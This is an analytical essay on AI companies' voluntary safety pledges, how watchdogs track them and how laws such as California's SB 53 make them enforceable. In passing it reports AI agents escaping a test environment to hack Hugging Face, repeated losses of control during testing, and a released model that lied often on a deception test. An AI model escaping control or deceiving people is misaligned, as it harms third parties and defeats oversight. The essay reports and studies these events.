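The law may even give the large company an advantage over smaller ones. If safety tests cost $50,000 for each type of toy, a company that sells a million of them pays 5 cents a toy, but a workshop that sells 5,000 pays $10. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Dana and Nadler note that some companies may exceed legal requirements in order to trigger tougher regulation for everyone.

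Leading companies also share a reputation with careless ones. After Bhopal, a chemical company with an excellent record could do little on its own to reassure a public that did not distinguish between chemical companies. A trade association can expel a careless member, but it has no power over a company that never joined.

Such companies want a law that requires what they already do, and tend to resist anything further. American chemical makers supported federal rules on plant security after the attacks of September 2001, when members of the association were already paying for security under Responsible Care. But they opposed proposals to make plants switch to less dangerous chemicals. The law Congress passed in 2006 barred the government from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure.

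A company's support for a law is useful evidence that the company can afford to comply, but poor evidence that the law is strict enough. This also applies to AI developers that support safety legislation.

### Voluntary codes that became law

Voluntary codes that became law are easier to find than ones that prevented a law, because statutes cite their sources, while bills are usually abandoned without explanation. The following examples show that a voluntary code can become law, but not how often this happens.

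ASTM International, a private standards body, had published a voluntary toy safety standard since the 1980s. In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys because of lead paint or small magnets that children could swallow. That September the largest American toy makers asked the federal government to require safety testing. Section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 turned most of the ASTM standard into federal law.

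The Act also lets ASTM keep writing the rules. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the federal safety commission objects within the first 90. Small workshops complained that the Act's testing requirements would ruin them, much as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. Congress eased the requirements for them in 2011.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the government two years to adopt existing private safety standards without the usual hearings. The new agency adopted them in bulk in 1971, including one on the shape of toilet seats. This gave it a full rulebook almost at once, but many of those standards had been meant as advice. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a scaffolding rule because the agency had changed the private code's "should" to "shall" without a hearing. The following year the agency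 revoked more than 900 of the provisions that critics had mocked as nitpicking.

**Supply chains.** In 2017 the European Union required importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold to check whether their purchases finance armed conflict. The regulation refers them to a model policy in guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That guidance was voluntary, but it was not purely an industry code, because governments wrote it with companies and campaigners.

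Swiss campaigners behind the Responsible Business Initiative sought to write a strict, binding version of the United Nations' voluntary principles on business and human rights into the constitution, according to *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022). In November 2020 the initiative won a narrow majority of the votes but failed because most cantons rejected it. A weaker law, which Parliament had prepared as an alternative, took effect in 2022.

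### What tips the balance

Companies tend to adopt voluntary codes when they face a credible threat. Nash finds that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Agencies in Japan and Europe use the threat of stricter rules to persuade companies to join voluntary programmes, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011).

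Companies have less reason to keep their promises when the threat of legislation fades. *Corporate climate promises are collapsing as companies retreat from green goals*, The Daily Climate's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that many of the more than 4,000 companies with climate pledges are abandoning or weakening them, especially in the United States, where regulatory pressure has eased. Some of those goals may also have proved more expensive than the companies expected, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the threat of legislation had kept them to their pledges.

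The threat of legislation causes delay when it stays credible but no law follows. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest between companies, activists who can organise a boycott, and a regulator. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but makes everyone wait longer for a settlement. A few extra years of delay are a nuisance if the harm done in the meantime is excess packaging, but could be catastrophic if it comes from unsafe reactors.

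Visible failures can end the delay. Parents could see Mattel's toy recalls and investors could see Enron's bankruptcy, but pollution from a chemical plant is much harder to see. King and Lenox could measure it only because Congress had passed a law in 1986, after Bhopal, requiring plants to report their toxic releases. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. In those industries, a weak programme could go on reassuring the public for years.

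How many companies join also matters. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary action did most to reduce public demand for regulation when the whole industry took part. Full participation also removes one reason for leading companies to want legislation, which is to bind competitors outside the programme. The firms in the accountants' peer review programme audited almost every American public company, so no large group of outsiders was undercutting them, and the system lasted until Enron collapsed. The toy makers had to compete with importers who could ignore the voluntary standard, and after the recalls they asked for federal regulation themselves.

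## AI safety pledges and the groups that track them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first large set of AI safety pledges, eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

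### Three sets of promises

The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They said they would label AI-made sound and pictures, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

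Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original promise to test new models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version instead covered any new model more powerful overall than the company's own best one.

In May 2024, sixteen organisations made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests its most capable models for and what it will do if it finds them. Each had to name the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system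 at all" if it couldn't. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the changes publicly.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that nine included conditions for halting a model's release and eight included conditions for halting its development.

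Each company decides for itself what it is trying to prevent. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists these definitions side by side.

### Checking one promise

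To check whether xAI has kept its Seoul promise, an outsider needs to know xAI's limit, how each new model measures against it, and whether xAI released the model anyway.

xAI made this unusually easy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, tells the story for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' safety policies. xAI published a complete framework in August 2025, six months late. Under one of its rules, xAI could not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger is arguably greater in models that carry out tasks on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

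The two sides disagree about which models the rule covers. As in MacLeod's example of damaged fruit, the answer depends on terms that the two sides should have settled in advance, but here only one side wrote them.

Most limits are harder to check than xAI's. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. Two honest experts could run the same tests and disagree about whether a model had reached that point, and only the company's judgment counts. Critics could catch xAI because it had published a number, which gives other companies a reason not to publish one.

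### The scorers and their scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all sixteen signatories on them. One question was whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

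The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 25 and Apple lowest with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven earned no points for it.

A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would also score zero. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight pledges, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. But they accepted company documents as proof of conduct, so a firm that exaggerated would score too high. The 53 per cent figure is therefore best read as a measure of how much the companies had shown the public.

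Other researchers have graded the safety frameworks themselves, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Twelve companies scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. Low marks are natural in a field this young, but a company that adopted all the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

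The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known grades. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, which together cover 37 indicators. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. An A is worth 4 points.

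| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, December 2025 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
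| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Small changes in score mean little. For example, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since December. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large for those additions to explain.

The Midas Project keeps two records that track the promises more closely. In February 2025, just after the Seoul deadline, it checked which of the sixteen signatories had published what they said they would. Most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Its other tracker, Watchtower, follows changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations.

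Much of the work of tracking AI safety pledges depends on a few people. Two trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, are both projects of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, and by the summer of 2026 neither had changed since September 2025. Unlike credit bureaus, which can charge lenders for their files, pledge trackers give their findings away.

### Objections to the grades

Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, defended itself in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argues that the index penalises it for releasing the weights of its models, which it does so that customers can adapt them and add the safeguards they need. It also argues that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe.

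The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing its safeguards by retraining the model, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, which it promised to write when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of its panel share that concern. Only two of the 37 indicators reflect the institute's position rather than a promise the company made. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose marks on both even if it kept every pledge it made.

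A more serious weakness is that the institute can't verify what companies tell it. It has to assume official reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Kadens saw the same problem in early modern London, where a cheat with a good cover story could confuse the record.

### The promise to pause

The most important change to any pledge came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

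When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

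Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether it will delay a model now depends on its competitors. The table summarises the terms for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

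| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
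| Anything else, such as a close race against careless rivals | No promise to delay |

The last row was the hardest case for the old promise, since a pause there would cost the most. Anthropic softened it in April 2026 by adding that the company might pause in other situations too, a change it described as mostly a clarification. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover.

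Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stops while others continue, it says, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

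According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because any other conclusion could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a strict promise can corrupt the tests it depends on, especially when the company that made the promise also runs the tests. On this view, a weaker promise is worth more if the company will keep it and would bend a stricter one.

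Critics reply that Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and that it got credit for a strong promise until keeping it became inconvenient. One commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying repeatedly that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give little weight to safety commitments from any AI company.

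Whether this was a breach depends on what Anthropic promised. Anthropic (2023) had written in version 1.0 that the framework would evolve over time, and the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did. It also changed the rule before anyone could point to a model that it should have held back. But the Seoul text also commits companies not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the limit, and it's hard to see how making that commitment depend on competitors counts as revising the approach to it. AI companies can revise their own frameworks, whereas a diamond club member who owes money can't change the club's rules on debt.

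Anthropic was not the only company to retreat from its pledges. The index's reviewers judged that OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated.

Conditional promises like these have a weakness when several companies make them at once. Suppose two companies each promise to be strict if the other is. They keep their word if both are strict, but also if both are careless. Each sees the other's safeguards only from outside, and the resulting doubt pushes both towards carelessness. As a way out, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed an option to slow or pause development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The institute notes that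 their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's overall score fell by only 0.01 and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers were grading the quality of the current framework, and the new one has features they liked, such as outside review of the company's risk reports. A company that drops a strong promise can therefore score better than one that keeps a modest promise. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, the judge records only whether a trader has paid for past cheating. None of the grading schemes keeps a similar record for AI companies, though the Midas Project's lists come closest.

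### A model held back

Companies sometimes choose to hold a model back. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI systems crossed thresholds in the first half of 2026 that the companies judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. One of these systems was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public only in June.

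This is a difficult test of a voluntary standard, because the abilities that made Mythos dangerous also made it valuable. Anthropic presumably gave up sales in the meantime, but it also had a great deal to lose if attackers used the model in a wave of cyberattacks, so its commercial interest partly favored caution. Anthropic also judged the danger itself, and outsiders cannot tell how often a company has found a model just as risky and released it anyway.

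### Who would punish a broken promise

Two of the four jobs in a reputation system, setting the standard and keeping the record, are at least partly done, though the companies write most of the standards and supply most of the evidence. They also decide most disputes in their own favour, because nobody else has the authority to.

A dispute between the Midas Project and Google shows the difficulty. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the old ones applied. It later added that it had done further tests, which it said confirmed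 the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the newer model. OpenAI had a similar dispute with critics over what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the kind of question that the abbot's court at a medieval fair would have settled within weeks.

The record also has to reach people who will act on it. The 2024 forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. The public mostly knew that some companies had safety plans and others didn't. Attention has grown since then. The press covers each edition of the index widely, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies,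 though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Five of the nine companies answered, which is better than the early response he described, but xAI, which dropped from fourth place to seventh, did not. It was the first time xAI had failed to reply since the index began.

The system is weakest at the fourth job, refusing to deal with offenders. Gallagher describes apparent breaches or retreats at four companies but names no customer, investor or government that punished any of them.

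A company that buys an AI model to write software is unlikely to be the victim if the developer skips a test for biological weapons. The harm would fall on strangers, as it did when diamond dealers bought stones from warlords. A customer who did care would also need a better developer to switch to, and the index's reviewers found that all four of its highest-scoring companies had weakened their promises to pause. The merchants Kadens describes in Mexican California put up with cheats because they, too, lacked better alternatives.

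Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers who fund the most advanced models won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. If so, investors are more likely to punish a company for keeping an expensive safety commitment than for breaking it.

Employees are well placed to notice when their company breaks a pledge, and skilled researchers are hard to replace, so they could do the company real damage by speaking out or leaving. But of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers criticised Meta for actively enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company, and noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

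The White House obtained its AI safety commitments without setting up any way to monitor them, as Wang and colleagues point out. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, but it acted under export controls and on national security grounds, not to enforce the commitments. Earlier, the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

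## AI safety pledges written into law

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million under California's SB 53. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework and follow it, so promises that used to depend on reputation are now legally enforceable. It does not set a required level of safety for models. New York and Illinois have passed versions of the same law, and the European Union has imposed similar duties through different legislation.

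### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to AGORA's copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before it is released, and the developer skips the test to get ahead of a rival. In 2025 it would have risked criticism from the Midas Project and a lower grade in the next AI Safety Index. Now California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, whether or not any customer cares. If the developer also says that it ran the test, it breaks the law a second time, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework.

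The legislature took the idea of published safety frameworks from the companies. In the Act's findings, it noted that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The Act absorbs private practice into law more loosely than Lord Mansfield absorbed the customs of English merchants, because an AI developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The Act does not stop the new version from being weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic therefore seems to have been free to drop its promise to pause, since it published its reasons.

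SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it protects unreleased model weights. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Because a company that promises little has little to breach, SB 53 gives companies one more reason to avoid exact limits like xAI's. It leaves it to pledge trackers to point out weak frameworks.

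### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 4 × 10^25 to refine it has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework. Smaller companies over the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the Act penalizes only large developers for violations.

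The Act limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination and job losses, however widespread.

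When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The state keeps the reports out of public records and, from 2027, will publish only anonymised annual totals. California may therefore build a better record of accidents than any pledge tracker has, but customers and investors won't be able to see which companies are in it, much as the public can't see nuclear plants' ratings.

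A developer may not stop staff whose job is to manage these risks from telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger, or punish them for doing so. A large developer must also let them report problems anonymously inside the company.

The penalty is small compared with the companies' revenue. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest the penalty applies to, takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours, and one with $10 billion does so about every 53 minutes. A court could find several violations in one release, but releasing a model a few weeks early could still be worth far more than the fines. A lawsuit may deter companies more through the information it uncovers, as Shapira argues of litigation in general, because the attorney general can demand internal documents that no tracker can get.

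Only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. A trader cheated at a medieval fair could take his own complaint to court, but a group that tracks pledges and finds a violation of SB 53 can only publish it and hope the attorney general acts.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Act was about five weeks old when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group said OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without the extra safeguards in the company's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity, meaning the company thought it could help cause serious harm through hacking. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI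 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in its tests and that its internal safety advisers agreed. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model.

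Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public tests of how well AI systems complete tasks on their own. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

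OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the same document in which it announced that the model had passed. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have rewritten it before the release, and SB 53 would have required only that it publish the change and the reason.

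SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading could excuse what OpenAI said about its compliance but leave it liable for the failure itself.

A judge could settle what the framework meant, which nobody could do when the Midas Project and Google disagreed over Deep Think. But the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

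Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI says it will assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

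This accusation is easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can look for the tiers. OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had tested the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI seems to have written one framework for the law while making its decisions under another, and a court would have to rule on which one binds it.

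### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

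In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

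The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

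The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over practices that another statute forbids. Bonta had good reason to start with the older laws. A court can use them to order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties when a company breaks its framework or misses a report.

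The attack also does not fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident well. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at another company met none of these conditions, even though hundreds of its agents had escaped its control.

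The suit opens a second way for a pledge to become enforceable. If a company tells customers that it tests its models in secure conditions and it doesn't, a state can treat the statement as deception under ordinary consumer law. The FTC has long treated broken privacy policies this way. This route doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used, and it exists even in states without AI laws. But a prosecutor has to show that the statement was misleading, which is hard when a pledge is vague.

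### New York, Illinois and Europe

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Ordinary deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
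| Outside checks | Company must say how far it used them | Company must say how far it used them | Compulsory yearly audit | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

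New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that reduced what developers had to do. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they brought the Act close to California's law.

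Published summaries give different start dates for the New York law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets it at 1 January 2027.

New York went further than California in one respect. Under SB 53, California mostly receives reports and relies on the attorney general to sue, while New York's law creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including extra reporting requirements. Each large developer must file a statement with the office before operating in New York and pay a share of the office's costs, much as American public companies pay for the PCAOB. The department has policed cybersecurity at financial firms for almost a decade, so developers may face an experienced regulator.

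Illinois added the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits require.

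The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as a company does in a financial audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor may worry that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract, and the Act does not create a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. The auditor judges whether the company kept its promises and how good its internal controls are, but not whether the promises were strict enough.

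Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because large developers offer their models throughout the United States. If so, the strictest version of each rule will tend to apply everywhere. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

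In Europe the law came before the detailed promises. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them against theft and attack. These duties start at a tenth of the American computing threshold, and the EU's AI Office can apply them to smaller models that it considers dangerous. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil the duties, so a Code of Practice supplies it.

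Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. It also calls for outside evaluation, unless the new model closely resembles one already known to be safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the work on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while companies said that calling for outside evaluation went beyond the Act.

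The Act delayed fines for these developers until 2 August 2026, so the European Commission has had the power to impose them, its strongest, for only a few months. It could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Why the stricter bills failed

California's first attempt at a law was much tougher. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener sponsored in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, placed duties on auditors, and made companies that rent out large computing clusters verify their customers' identities.

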